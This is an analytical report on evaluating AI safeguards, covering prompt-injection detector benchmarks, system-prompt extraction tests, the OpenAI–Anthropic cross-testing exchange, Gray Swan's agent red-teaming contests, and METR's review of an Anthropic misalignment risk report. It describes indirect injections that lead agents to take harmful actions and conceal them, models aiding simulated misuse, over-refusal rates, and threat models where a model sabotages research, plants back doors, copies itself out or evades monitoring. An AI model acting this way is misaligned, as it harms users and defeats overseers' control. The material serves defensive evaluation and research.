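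The academic researchers Akinrele and Gowda (2026) saw the same instability when they compared their own detectors in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*. No kind of detector led on every test. Larger language-based models did best overall, but a simple model based on word counts stayed competitive on a set of difficult injections. False positives are more predictable than detection. Liu compared how the guards ranked on the two agent benchmarks, using a measure that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. It was 0.67 for false positives and 0.28 for detection.

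### Random splits and movable thresholds

Fomin, who works at the security vendor Zenity, found that across four language models, randomly splitting public datasets overstated the AUC by 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points compared with holding out a whole dataset. On one dataset, accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1%. A separate program could tell which dataset a text came from 96.6% of the time, so guards could easily use the source as a shortcut. None of the seven standard remedies Fomin tried closed the gap.

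Gate's headline results, including its published F1 of 97.4% at a 1% false positive rate over 12,111 items, come from this kind of random split. The final-stage classifier was trained on some items from each dataset and tested on the rest, while many of its rivals may never have seen those datasets. Its eight first places on public tests are therefore partly due to this advantage. *Gate AI* checks for near-identical items across the training and test sets, but a guard can learn a dataset's style without any duplicates.

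Changing the threshold can raise a score just as easily. On its makers' 50 items, GuardNet had an F1 of 0.77 at the usual threshold of 0.5 and 0.92 after they raised it to 0.65. With so few items, a few changed decisions can produce that improvement. For the 200 public items, the makers again tried every threshold and reported the best result for each guard, which no buyer could do with real traffic.

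Setting a separate threshold for each dataset can make a comparison fairer if it gives both guards the same false positive rate. *Gate AI* does this where a rival has published its rate, although its rankings use a single threshold for all datasets. For rivals other than Lakera, it includes these extra comparisons only when the new threshold improves Gate's score, so those comparisons can't show whether Gate is better.

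Fomin's comparison also has a problem that favours Fomin's guard. At default thresholds, the guard caught 66.7% of injections in outside material, against 37.3% for Prompt Guard 2. But it also flagged 6.8% of harmless items, against 0.4% for Prompt Guard 2, so some of its lead comes from flagging more. On the other hand, Fomin tested the guard only on datasets it hadn't trained on, and nobody can guarantee that for a rival's guard.

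### Commercial guards

Neither Liu nor Ivo tested commercial guards that run only on their makers' servers. The most detailed comparison of paid products in these sources is between Gate and its rival Lakera Guard. *Gate AI* takes Lakera's scores from third-party papers, which is better than having a competitor configure the product. But some of those papers date from autumn 2024, while Gate's results are from June 2026, and Lakera may have replaced its guard several times in between.

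The size of Gate's lead depends on the assumed false positive rate for Lakera. On the two datasets where the papers give both Lakera's F1 and its false positive rate, Gate leads by 6.4 and 3.0 percentage points. For three others no rate was available, so *Gate AI* assumed 1%, and one of these shows a lead of 30 points. If Lakera's guard actually ran at 0.1%, Gate was allowed ten times as many false positives, which would have made it easier for Gate to catch attacks.

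Lakera's marketing advertises false positive rates as low as 0.1% to 0.2%. According to *Gate AI*, these come from Lakera's internal test, after the guard has been adjusted to a particular customer. In the third-party papers, the rate was 12.4% on harmless prompts designed to look suspicious and 17.4% on another harmless set. Both sets of figures could be correct. The lower rates are more relevant to a customer who will get the adjusted version, but the customer can't confirm them before signing up.

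Leading on public datasets may not mean much either. Gate ranks first of 28 on a small dataset from deepset, but HiddenLayer, another vendor, advises caution with that dataset because many of its attacks try to provoke politically biased statements, which few companies would consider a main security risk. *Gate AI* also notes that the product customers use had extra training on internal data, so its results may differ from the published ones.

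A buyer could settle some of this by testing products and publishing the results, if the contract allows it. Some database companies have long used licence terms known as DeWitt clauses, which forbid customers to publish benchmark results without permission. Researchers have published scores for Lakera's guard, so such restrictions haven't kept all results on commercial guards private. A company should still check for such a clause before it pays for a comparison it hopes to share. It could use the results itself under a publishing ban, but every other buyer would have to repeat the tests.

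### An output filter that held

Ivo's text search did surprisingly well for five simple patterns. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026), a simple rule did better than everything else tested. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells security testing. They hid three secret codes in a chatbot's system prompt and had an attacking model make ten attempts per round to extract them, learning from the replies.

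The researchers tested nine configurations, including one with no defence, with more than 20,000 attacks. After 25 rounds, none of the defended configurations had leaked everything. In longer runs, a filter on incoming messages failed at round 39 and a warning in the system prompt failed at round 49. Placing security rules at both the start and the end of the prompt lasted until round 277. The two configurations with an output filter, which blocks any answer containing text from the system prompt, leaked nothing in 500 rounds. The researchers report no leaks in 15,000 attacks over six runs, but six runs of 5,000 attacks would total 30,000, so 15,000 may be the number for each configuration.

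The zero is less informative than it looks, because the scoring program detected leaks the same way the filter did, by searching for exact text from the system prompt. The filter would already have blocked any answer that the program would have counted as a leak. An answer that gave away a code in altered form could have passed both. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They don't report how often the filter blocked harmless answers.

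The claim that only the output filter withstood the attacks also needs qualifying. When the researchers combined all the other defences without it, 23 of 5,000 attacks counted as leaks, but the worst scored 0.10, and a single secret code would have scored 0.30. The combined defences therefore leaked parts of the instructions but none of the secrets in recognizable form.

The filter is still a good idea for a company that must keep a known code out of a chatbot's replies, and only the company knows the code. Deep and colleagues also give better advice, to keep such codes out of the prompt altogether. An exact-text rule can't help Ivo in the same way, because a contract can be worded to mislead a reviewer in too many ways to list.

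### When to build and when to buy

The best reason to build a guard is that the organization's material is unlike anything the vendors trained on. Ivo had contracts, knew which questions customers would ask about them, and wanted to catch false claims of prior approval, which no ready-made guard was designed to detect. It already had a language model reading every document, so writing instructions for a second check presumably took little work compared with training a classifier. But a guard built this way still depends on an outside supplier. When Anthropic retires Haiku 4.5, Ivo will have to test whether its instructions work as well with the next model.

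A vendor's main advantage is the range of attacks it sees. One public collection listed by HiddenLayer, from a hacking game run by Lakera, has 280,000 entries, though many are repetitive. A vendor with many customers can add attacks that no single customer would encounter. Vendors can also spread the cost of updates across their customers, but an update may not help a particular buyer. The second version of ProtectAI's detector flagged 414 of Ivo's 683 contracts, while the first had flagged 4. ProtectAI has since archived the project.

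Speed may determine which detector an organization chooses for a chatbot, because a delay of a few seconds would annoy someone waiting for a reply. The same delay hardly matters for a contract that a lawyer will read tomorrow. Neves and colleagues report that GuardNet takes about 50 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, roughly 400 times faster than the general models they ran on the same hardware. Ivo didn't measure how long its guard takes.

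Whether a company prefers an in-house, bought or free detector, it can easily measure false alarms on its own documents. The test needs no attacks and almost no labelling, because nearly every flag on ordinary past documents will be false. If a detector passes 300 typical documents without a flag, its false positive rate is below about 1%, by the 3/n rule. If the detector needs a different threshold, the company should choose one using some of the documents and check it on the rest.

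The company should also set up the outside product properly before rejecting it. Liu found that one guard, Sheltron, flagged 85.6% of harmless τ-bench outputs when its input carried a generic label, but 4.4% when the label identified the text as tool output. A team that has just finished its own guard may not take the time to read a rival's documentation, and could then reject a usable product because of its own set-up mistake. Detection is harder to test fairly than false alarms because someone has to write the attacks. That person should not have helped build the in-house guard and should not know which guard is which when judging the results.

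## Head-to-head comparisons between rival developers' safeguards

A rival developer is a promising tester of safeguards because it knows how to break them and gains nothing from a flattering result. In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models. Since September 2024, the security company Gray Swan has held contests in which the same people attack many developers' models. These comparisons avoid some of the problems of developers testing their own models, but their rankings still depend heavily on which tests are used and who grades the results.

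### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

OpenAI (2025) compared Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with its own GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The tests covered jailbreaks, conflicts between a developer's instructions and a user's, invented facts, and scheming, in which a model might break a rule and then lie about it. Both companies relaxed some safeguards outside the model that would have interfered with the tests. The exchange therefore compared the resistance that each company had trained into its models, and it provides little evidence about filters like Constitutional Classifiers.

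For its main jailbreak test, OpenAI took 60 forbidden questions, disguised each in about 20 ways, and had a grading model score how harmful the answers were. The headline score averages the worst tenth of the results. OpenAI's reasoning models scored slightly better than the two Claude models, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did clearly worse. But OpenAI's staff read a large selection of the apparent failures and concluded that grading errors explained most of the gap between Claude and their own reasoning models.

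The grading errors affected every model but were more common for Claude, because the grader handled blunt refusals better than tactful ones. In one case, a landlord wanted to turn away elderly and disabled tenants without admitting it. Sonnet 4 refused outright, which the grader counted as resistance. Opus 4 explained how to screen all applicants by the same lawful criteria, but the grader marked its answer as a successful jailbreak. OpenAI deserves credit for reading the answers when it could have just published its lead.

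In another test, the model played a maths tutor who must not give away the solution. OpenAI's reasoning models did well, but so did Sonnet 4 with reasoning switched off, which beat Opus 4 with reasoning by a wide margin. OpenAI's models also accept a "developer message", a separate channel for standing instructions. When OpenAI used it, o3 scored above 0.98 and GPT-4.1 above 0.75. OpenAI left these scores out of the main comparison because Claude had no such channel. Excluding them makes the comparison of models fairer, but it leaves out a protection that only OpenAI's customers would get.

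Claude did best at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. Both Claude models matched o3's perfect score at protecting a password, and they beat o3 at keeping to the rules over several rounds of pressure. However, OpenAI ran the pressure test by replaying, word for word, attacks that people had found while working on OpenAI's models. OpenAI says this makes Claude's good result unsurprising. OpenAI also developed nearly all of its 13 scheming scenarios against its own smaller reasoning models, but in those it found almost no difference between the two companies' models.

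Makers of guards mostly did well on the tests they had written. But a developer's own test set can put its models at a disadvantage, probably because its red team keeps the attacks that worked on those models. If the developer then trains the models on those attacks, the disadvantage can become an advantage. Readers can't tell whether a test favors the developer's models without knowing whether the developer trained on it.

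Anthropic relied more on long simulated conversations. According to a summary of its report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, agents based on Claude held thousands of these conversations with the models, and an investigating agent carried out 50 open-ended audits of each model, of about 100 turns each. Anthropic also built fictional scenarios by hand. It found that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini cooperated with simulated misuse much more readily than o3 or the Claude models, giving detailed help with requests about drugs, biological weapons and terrorist attacks, often after little persuasion. Anthropic rated o3 as better behaved than its own Opus 4 on most measures, though o3 refused inappropriately in about 4% of the extreme scenarios, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4.

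Anthropic acknowledged that its set-up may have put OpenAI's reasoning models at a disadvantage, because most of the tests ran them in a text format that didn't follow OpenAI's recommendations. Claude models also did much of the summarizing and scoring. If they favoured Claude, the poor results for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini could be somewhat exaggerated. The same bias can't explain why o3 beat Opus 4, so that result is more convincing.

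OpenAI's o4-mini was among the best models at resisting jailbreaks in OpenAI's tests but among the worst at refusing misuse in Anthropic's. VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* obscures this conflict by reporting that both companies found reasoning models such as o3 and o4-mini resistant to jailbreaks. Both results could be accurate, because OpenAI's main test disguised single requests, while Anthropic's agents talked to the model at length, sometimes after giving it permissive standing instructions. A company choosing between o4-mini and Sonnet 4 could reach opposite conclusions depending on which report it read.

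It is unclear whether the companies have repeated the exchange. eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI* quotes Anthropic as expecting such closely coordinated work to remain "a small part of our safety evaluation portfolio". Commercial rivalry also puts access at risk. According to Crouse's *Claude API Controversy* (2025), Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude on August 1, 2025, before the reports came out. Anthropic had found OpenAI engineers using Claude Code to test GPT-5, in breach of Anthropic's terms of service, while OpenAI said it used the access for ordinary benchmarking and safety work.

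Researchers at Anthropic have continued to test frontier models with outside partners. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes failures such as sabotaging code and assisting fraud. But a developer has less reason to be careful when it tests a rival's models alone than when that rival is about to publish a report on the developer's models.

### Gray Swan's contests

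In Gray Swan's contests, the same pool of participants attacks models from different developers. One contest produced the Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes that contest's successor, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, in which 464 people competed for $40,000 over three weeks. They made 271,588 attempts on 13 models from nine developers, and 8,648 succeeded. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) dates the Arena's first round to the last quarter of 2025 and lists five more by August 2026.

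In each of the 41 scenarios, an agent was partway through a routine job, such as sorting email or reviewing code. The contestant could see the conversation so far and wrote part of something the agent was about to read. An attack usually counted as a success only if the agent took a specified harmful action and then gave the user a final answer that didn't reveal it. A program checked the action and a grading model scored the answer.

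Gray Swan hid the models' names behind random pseudonyms, which differed for each contestant and were listed alphabetically, so the order of the models was also random. Contestants who had heard that Claude was hard to break therefore couldn't avoid it from the start. They could still abandon any model they failed to break in their first few tries, or recognize a familiar writing style. Most models faced between 130 and 160 contestants, but Claude Opus 4.5 received about 12,000 attempts and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 19,600.

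The attack success rate ranged from 0.5% for Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini. Contestants beat Gemini at least once in all 37 scenarios included in the results, but beat Opus in only 13. Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because a real attacker rarely sees the whole conversation. Contestants did have that advantage, but the rates also count careless and exploratory attempts, so someone who has already found a working attack can succeed much more than 8.5% of the time.

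The requirement to hide the attack widened the gap between the models. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and also satisfied the grading model in about 53% of those cases. Opus satisfied the grading model in only 24% of such cases, so its overall attack success rate of 0.5% implies that it took the harmful action in about 2% of attempts. Counting harmful actions alone, Gemini was roughly 8 times as vulnerable as Opus, compared with 17 times when the attack also had to be hidden. This estimate is rough because nine scenarios used only one of the two checks. For an irreversible action, such as sending private files to a stranger, the smaller ratio is probably more relevant, because the user is harmed even if the agent mentions it afterwards.

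Like the exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic, the contest tested models without the filters around them. Gray Swan asked vendors to switch off any filters that were on by default. It also switched off reasoning for most models, in fairness to those without it, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2 kept theirs. The contest therefore didn't rank the products customers use. Its scoring also rewarded excessive caution, since attacks would almost never have succeeded against a model that dropped its task whenever anything looked suspicious.

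Anthropic proposed the contest and commented on its design, and Claude models had the lowest attack success rates. Contestants probably didn't go easier on Claude, because the models' names were hidden. Anthropic could more easily have influenced the rules, such as which safeguards to leave out, even without meaning to favour itself. OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and both government institutes had staff among the paper's authors and gave feedback on it. Google, whose model came last, had no staff among the authors.

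Later contests have been larger and closer to real use. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection sponsored $300,000 in prizes for a contest that began in October 2026. According to Reflection's report, entrants attack production agent harnesses, the software that companies deploy around their models. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that the models in its public contests have guardrails, and that the company uses models without them only in some private contests, with vetted participants who sign confidentiality agreements.

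Attacking an AI agent takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot did, and Fredrikson says that fewer people are now both able and willing to do it. So if attack success rates fall from one contest to the next, the models may have improved, or the best attackers may have stayed away.

### Who gets the attacks

AISI and CAISI receive the full data from the contest, so they can run the complete benchmark themselves. A developer receives the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models, which anyone can download, but not those on its competitors' closed models. The public gets the testing software and 95 attacks on a Qwen model. Gray Swan considered these attacks safe to release because none of them had worked on the closed models.

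*Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) explains that developers can use their share of the attacks to train defences, while the attacks they don't receive keep the benchmark useful. The arrangement protects each company from its rivals, but part of the benchmark is no longer held out for the developers who took part. A developer that trains on the attacks that beat its last model should do better on the next test, whether or not it has become more resistant to new attacks. Companies outside the arrangement don't have this advantage.

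The benchmark was a sample of 2,679 successful attacks, with at most nine for each combination of model and scenario. Gray Swan replayed them on the 13 models and two others. They succeeded 53% of the time on the Qwen model and 2.5% of the time on Opus 4.5. Attacks that originally succeeded against Opus worked on each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time, but none of those that originally succeeded against Qwen worked on Opus.

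This is a much higher rate of transfer than Jain and colleagues found, perhaps because their attacks were whole sequences tailored to one model's replies. It also means that attacks from strong models make a much harder test. Only 44 of the 2,679 attacks came from Opus, so an average over the whole list mostly measures resistance to attacks that beat weaker models.

### Opus 5 at 2.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 20.0%

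In July 2026 Anthropic used a Gray Swan benchmark to compare Opus 5 with its rivals. Schneier on Security gives the attack success rates within 15 attempts as 2.0% for Opus 5, 16.5% for Muse Spark (the best-performing rival), and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's cheaper models, Terra and Luna, did worse, at 30.4% and 43.9%. A single attempt on Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, which is higher than the rate for 15 attempts on Opus 5.

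According to TechFeed, the benchmark covers 28 scenarios with 1,130 attacks, and Anthropic developed it with Gray Swan, AISI and CAISI. It replaced the ART benchmark, on which Claude models had come close to a perfect score. Replacing a test that has become too easy is sensible, but Anthropic helped design the new one, got the best score on it, and published the result in its own system card.

If Opus 5's 2.0% is an average over the 28 scenarios, it amounts to about half of one scenario (28 × 0.02 = 0.56). All of its failures could come from a single scenario in which an attacker with 15 tries succeeds about half the time, and a different choice of scenarios could easily halve or double the rate. Sol's 20.0% amounts to 5.6 scenarios, so its failures must have come from at least six. Sol was probably the more vulnerable model, as Trajectory Labs' comparison of Claude Code with Codex also suggests,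 but the exact factor of ten is much less certain.

The benchmark is also a static test for any model released after its attacks were written, and Anthropic had probably received some of them. An adaptive attacker would probably succeed against Opus 5 more than 2.0% of the time.

Gray Swan also does business with the companies it ranks. Kahn reports that it helps Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind stress-test their models before release. Gray Swan would risk losing Anthropic or OpenAI as a customer if it favoured the other. It has a more obvious interest in showing that every model is vulnerable, because it sells protection against this problem. Dziemian's article on the contest ends by inviting readers to book a demonstration of the company's testing and monitoring tools. The contest did show that every model was vulnerable, but contestants needed thousands of attempts on the strongest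 models to get a few dozen successes.

### Published measures that do not line up

Most buyers have only the developers' own figures to compare. VentureBeat complained in 2026 that four developers had each disclosed different information about prompt injection. Anthropic reported separate results for four uses of Opus 4.8. OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a single score for known attacks on connectors, which link the model to other services. Google claimed better resistance without giving a number. Meta tested its guard software on AgentDojo, where it cut the attack success rate from 17.6% to 1.75%.

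OpenAI's score fell from 0.998 for an earlier model to 0.963 for GPT-5.5. If the score is the share of attacks the model resisted, the share that succeeded rose about eighteenfold, from 0.2% to 3.7%, though the change looks small on a scale where 1 is perfect.

VentureBeat treats the high rate of 31.5% that Anthropic published for Opus 4.8 in a browser as a sign of openness, which seems fair. The rate falls to 0.5% with Anthropic's added safeguards, but a company that builds its own product on the model doesn't get these automatically. A buyer who compared headline numbers would have favoured developers that tested less or published nothing.

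Figures from a single source can differ almost as much. Gray Swan's tests gave three single-attempt attack success rates for Opus 4.5: 0.5% in the contest, 2.5% when it replayed the winning attacks, and 4.7%, as The Decoder reported, on an older benchmark of strong attacks. All three are valid, because the contest counted every attempt, however casual, while the benchmarks included only attacks that had already worked on at least one model.

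Rankings can change too. The next table compares the Gray Swan results for four Claude models with results Anthropic published for its own browser test. The browser figures are success rates per attempt, with extended reasoning and without added safeguards.

| Model | Gray Swan benchmark, within 15 attempts | Anthropic's browser test, per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 2.0% | 3.7% |
| Mythos 5 | 2.6% | 29.7% |
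| Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | 31.5% |
| Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | 0.9% |

Sonnet 5 ranks last of the four models on one test and first on the other. Mythos 5 looks almost as robust as Opus 5 on the Gray Swan test but falls further behind it in a browser. All four models come from one company, so differences between companies' testing methods can't explain this. A buyer who needs a browsing agent would learn little from the Gray Swan results.

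The number of attacks in a test can also be misleading. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports on a November 2026 study from the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology. The researchers used two automated tools to attack the same small model. One found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. They then trained one copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies with new kinds of attack. In the worst case, attackers hijacked the copy trained on the larger collection in 19 of 40 tasks and the other copy in 11.

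Chance could explain a gap of that size in 40 tasks, but the same pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups. The researchers attribute it to a tool repeatedly rewording a trick once it finds one that works. Both tools have checks meant to enforce variety, but the checks measure differences in wording, so superficial changes can satisfy them.

Human attackers repeat themselves too. In Gray Swan's contest, one person used a single template for 63 of the sampled attacks, across 21 scenarios and nine models. Gray Swan removed only exact duplicates, so an attack that differed by one character counted as new. The total of 8,648 successful attacks is therefore a poor measure of how many different weaknesses people found. Likewise, a safeguard that "blocked 5,000 attacks" may have blocked a few dozen tricks many times over.

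### Whom to keep in the dark

Hiding developers' names from attackers stops them from trying harder against a company they dislike or giving up early on one with a strong reputation. But graders who know whose answers they are reading may still credit a borderline answer to careful refusal when it comes from their own company's model and to luck when it comes from a rival's. Analysts also make judgment calls, such as whether to exclude a test case as broken or count two attacks as the same. If they can see which safeguard is winning, they may scrutinize an unwelcome result more closely than a welcome one.

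Graders matter most when scoring requires judgement. A program can check whether an agent sent a file to the wrong address, and it will treat every developer alike. It is harder to determine whether an answer gives useful help to a criminal, and testers usually leave this to a model. OpenAI's grader penalized Claude's way of declining, which nobody intended. Hiding Claude's name from the grader wouldn't have prevented this, because the style of the answers affected the scores.

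Models may also favour their own work when they act as graders. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, a study shared in 2024 by Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, found this bias. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Epoch AI, November 2026) found a similar problem in more recent models. On tasks from Epoch AI's own research, the six models tested preferred their own output to better work by people. Neither study was about safeguards, so the size of the effect on a jailbreak score is unknown. Still, if Claude grades Claude against GPT, the few points that often separate two good safeguards could easily be due to the grader.

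A model can still identify problems with another model from the same developer. Anthropic had Claude Mythos 5 compare a draft of its alignment assessment of Opus 5 with the company's internal discussions. Mythos 5 described the draft as honest but identified two significant shortfalls. One was that the draft understated how often Opus 5 made confident claims and later retracted them. Anthropic revised the text in response. But no other company's model did the same review, so there is no way to tell what Mythos 5 overlooked.

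The simplest precaution is to use grading models from companies with no product in the comparison. People should also read a random sample of the answers, including some that the grader marked as safe. OpenAI's staff looked mainly at apparent failures, which is a good way to find refusals that were wrongly marked as failures but would not reveal harmful answers that were marked as safe.

### A blind comparison, step by step

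A company that wants to compare its own filter with an external one could combine the best features of these tests. The steps below are for filters that screen documents for prompt injections before an agent reads them.

1. **Agree on the threat.** The company and the vendor write down what counts as an attack and which instructions in a document are harmless. The company also states how large a difference would make it switch. If it waits until the results are in, it can always find a reason to keep its own filter.
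2. **Have outsiders write the attacks.** Neither the in-house team nor the vendor contributes any. The outsiders sort their attacks by method, so that 50 rewordings don't count as 50 attacks.
3. **Give attackers equal budgets.** For each attack goal, they get the same number of tries against each filter, perhaps 50, and see the result after each try. Half of them start with one filter and half with the other, because practice on the first will help with the second.
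4. **Match the false positive rates.** The testers set each filter's threshold so that it flags 1% of a batch of harmless documents, then check the rate on a second batch. Three flags in 300 documents are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.2% to 2.9%, so each batch should contain several thousand.
5. **Hide the names.** Someone with no stake in the result puts both filters behind the same interface, labels them A and B by a coin toss, and keeps the key. The interface gives the same reply after the same delay whichever filter is running, since an error message or a slow response could identify it. Attackers, graders and analysts learn the names only after the analysis is finished.
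6. **Hold cases back.** Both sides freeze their versions before the test, and neither sees the attacks beforehand. This needs particular care if the external filter runs on the vendor's servers, where the vendor could watch the test traffic and make changes. The testers also keep some cases unused, so that they can check any later repair on attacks its builders haven't seen.
7. **Publish everything.** Both sides agree in advance to publish the result whoever wins, with the versions, the number of tries, and every excluded case and the reason for excluding it. They can give the attack texts to a government institute instead of the public.

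Gray Swan's contest used outside attackers, gave them feedback after each attempt and hid the models' names. It did not set an equal attack budget for each model or control for false alarms. Adding these would cost money, and equal budgets would also make the contest less fun because participants would have to keep attacking models they would rather abandon. A company comparing only two filters can more easily pay a small team to run a test with both features.

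Some vendors will refuse to take part, especially if they must agree to publish a loss. A company can still do most of this alone with a product it has bought, as long as the contract allows the testing. But it can't easily find a neutral person to hold the key, and may have to settle for a colleague from another department who had no part in building the filter.

### An example with 200 attacks

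In a hypothetical comparison, outsiders bring 200 different attacks, and a filter "catches" an attack if it blocks every attempt within the budget.

| | External filter catches | External filter misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house filter catches | 160 | 10 | 170 |
| In-house filter misses | 16 | 14 | 30 |
| Total | 176 | 24 | 200 |

The external filter caught 176 of the 200 attacks (88%), and the other filter caught 170 (85%). The two filters gave the same result on 174 attacks, so only the 26 that one caught and the other missed can show which is better. The external filter caught 16 of those, and the other filter caught 10.

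If the filters were equally good, each of these 26 would be like a coin toss. The exact paired test (a version of McNemar's test) gives the chance of a split at least this uneven in either direction:

p = 2 × [C(26,0) + C(26,1) + … + C(26,10)] / 2^26 ≈ 0.33,

where C(26,k) is the number of ways to choose k attacks out of 26. Two equally good filters that disagreed on 26 attacks would produce a gap this large about a third of the time. The split would have to be at least 19 to 7 before p fell below the usual limit of 0.05.

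The 95% confidence interval for the external filter's advantage runs from about −2 to +8 percentage points, so this result doesn't show that the filters are equally good. If the true advantage is 3 points and the filters still give different results on 13% of attacks, a test would need about 1,100 attacks to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Few companies could pay for that many different adaptive attacks. Most will have to decide on weaker evidence, and they shouldn't describe a small test as proof that their own filter is just as good.

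Repeated attacks could also reverse the result. If 10 of the 16 attacks that only the external filter caught were rewordings of one trick, counting that trick once would leave 7 attacks in the external filter's favour and 10 in the in-house filter's. The outsiders should therefore group the attacks before anyone knows the results, because an analyst who grouped them afterwards could choose which filter won.

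The company's decision should depend on why it ran the test. If it wants to stop maintaining its own filter, the result is encouraging, because the external filter is unlikely to be more than about 2 points worse. If the external filter is expensive and the in-house one is cheap to run, the company has no good reason to switch.

The company could also use both filters, which together miss 14 of the 200 attacks. If the filters' errors were independent, together they would miss only three or four, so they share many weaknesses. Adding the external filter would still stop 16 of the 30 attacks that currently get through, but the pair could produce up to twice as many false alarms as either filter alone. Before paying for a second filter, the company should therefore check how many more attacks its own filter would catch if it were allowed to flag 2% of harmless documents instead of 1%.

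## Outside review of a laboratory's own risk report

A company's judgment that its most capable model is safe to run depends on a long argument in which test scores are only one part, so a blind comparison can't check it the way it can check which of two filters stops more attacks. Anthropic publishes such arguments in its risk reports, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has reviewed several of them. In October 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. METR thought the claim was probably right but that the report supported it poorly.

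### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is 186 pages long and covers the company's models as of July 15. The most capable were Mythos 5 and "Model 2", an internal model that was slightly more capable overall. The section on misalignment is about a model that uses its wide access inside an organization to tamper with systems or decisions. Anthropic considers eight ways this could lead to catastrophe. For example, a model could alter the results of safety research, hide a back door in code for a later model to use, or copy itself to computers outside the company.

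Anthropic divides misalignment into kinds and argues separately about each.

| Kind of misalignment | Why Anthropic considers the risk low |
|---|---|
| Already known | The examples so far come from models trying to do well at a task, and none was catastrophic |
| Unknown, present in most situations | Similar earlier models didn't show it, and Anthropic's alignment tests would probably have revealed it |
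| Unknown, present only in certain situations | A model would have to get many steps right to cause a catastrophe, and current models aren't capable enough |
| Planted by a person or another model | It would be hard to hide, and few people have a motive |

Anthropic also argues that its staff would usually catch a misaligned model in time. This argument assumes that the model would probably have to try more than once, that some attempts would happen where Anthropic monitors, that the monitoring would flag at least one, and that staff would then act. If each step had a 90% chance of holding, given the ones before it, all four would hold about 66% of the time. For unknown misalignment that is present in most situations, Anthropic says only that it is "somewhat likely" to limit the harm.

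Much of this depends on another claim, that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", the ability to deliberately undermine Anthropic's oversight. If the claim is true, it is reassuring that Anthropic has found no sign of severe hidden misalignment. If it is false, a misaligned model could have left no sign either. Suppose someone starts with a 10% suspicion that a model is severely misaligned, and oversight would reveal this with probability d. After a search that finds nothing, the suspicion should fall to

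0.1 × (1 − d) / (1 − 0.1 × d).

That is about 1% if d is 90%, 5% if d is 50%, and 9% if d is 10%. The starting figure of 10% is invented, but the same formula applies to any starting figure, so an outsider checking Anthropic's conclusion mostly needs to know how good the oversight is.

Anthropic acknowledges the problem, and the first limitation it lists is that models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes. It also had Claude review the assessment. This may have caught mistakes, but it is hardly an independent check because the assessment is about Claude models.

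### METR's verdict

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

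The reason for the agreement matters more than the agreement itself. If the models couldn't have caused a catastrophe anyway, Anthropic's safeguards deserve no more credit than the guards in front of GPT-5 Mini did. The safeguards may still be good, but in that case the absence of a catastrophe isn't evidence that they are.

Reassurance of this kind also goes out of date as models improve. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. A verdict about July's models could therefore be a poor guide to the models Anthropic has by the following spring.

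The internal risk report included examples that Anthropic left out of the public version. After reading them, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold the examples, because details of a monitoring failure could help someone repeat it. But the omission made the public report more reassuring than the internal one about monitoring, which the rest of the argument depends on. The most useful thing the review did was probably to tell readers that the missing evidence was unfavourable without publishing it.

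Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues report that it redacted nothing, and that its comments led to small changes in wording and method but none in the conclusions. Anthropic seems not to have published a point-by-point reply. Its main response to this kind of criticism was to promise METR much deeper access, five days before the review appeared. That access should improve the next review, but it doesn't supply the evidence that METR found missing from this report.

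### Five reviews in thirteen months

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk from the company's summer 2025 models was "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic released the report with an internal review and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In March 2026, METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, using private evidence that included five passages missing from the public version of the report and a draft of Anthropic's internal review (METR, 2026).

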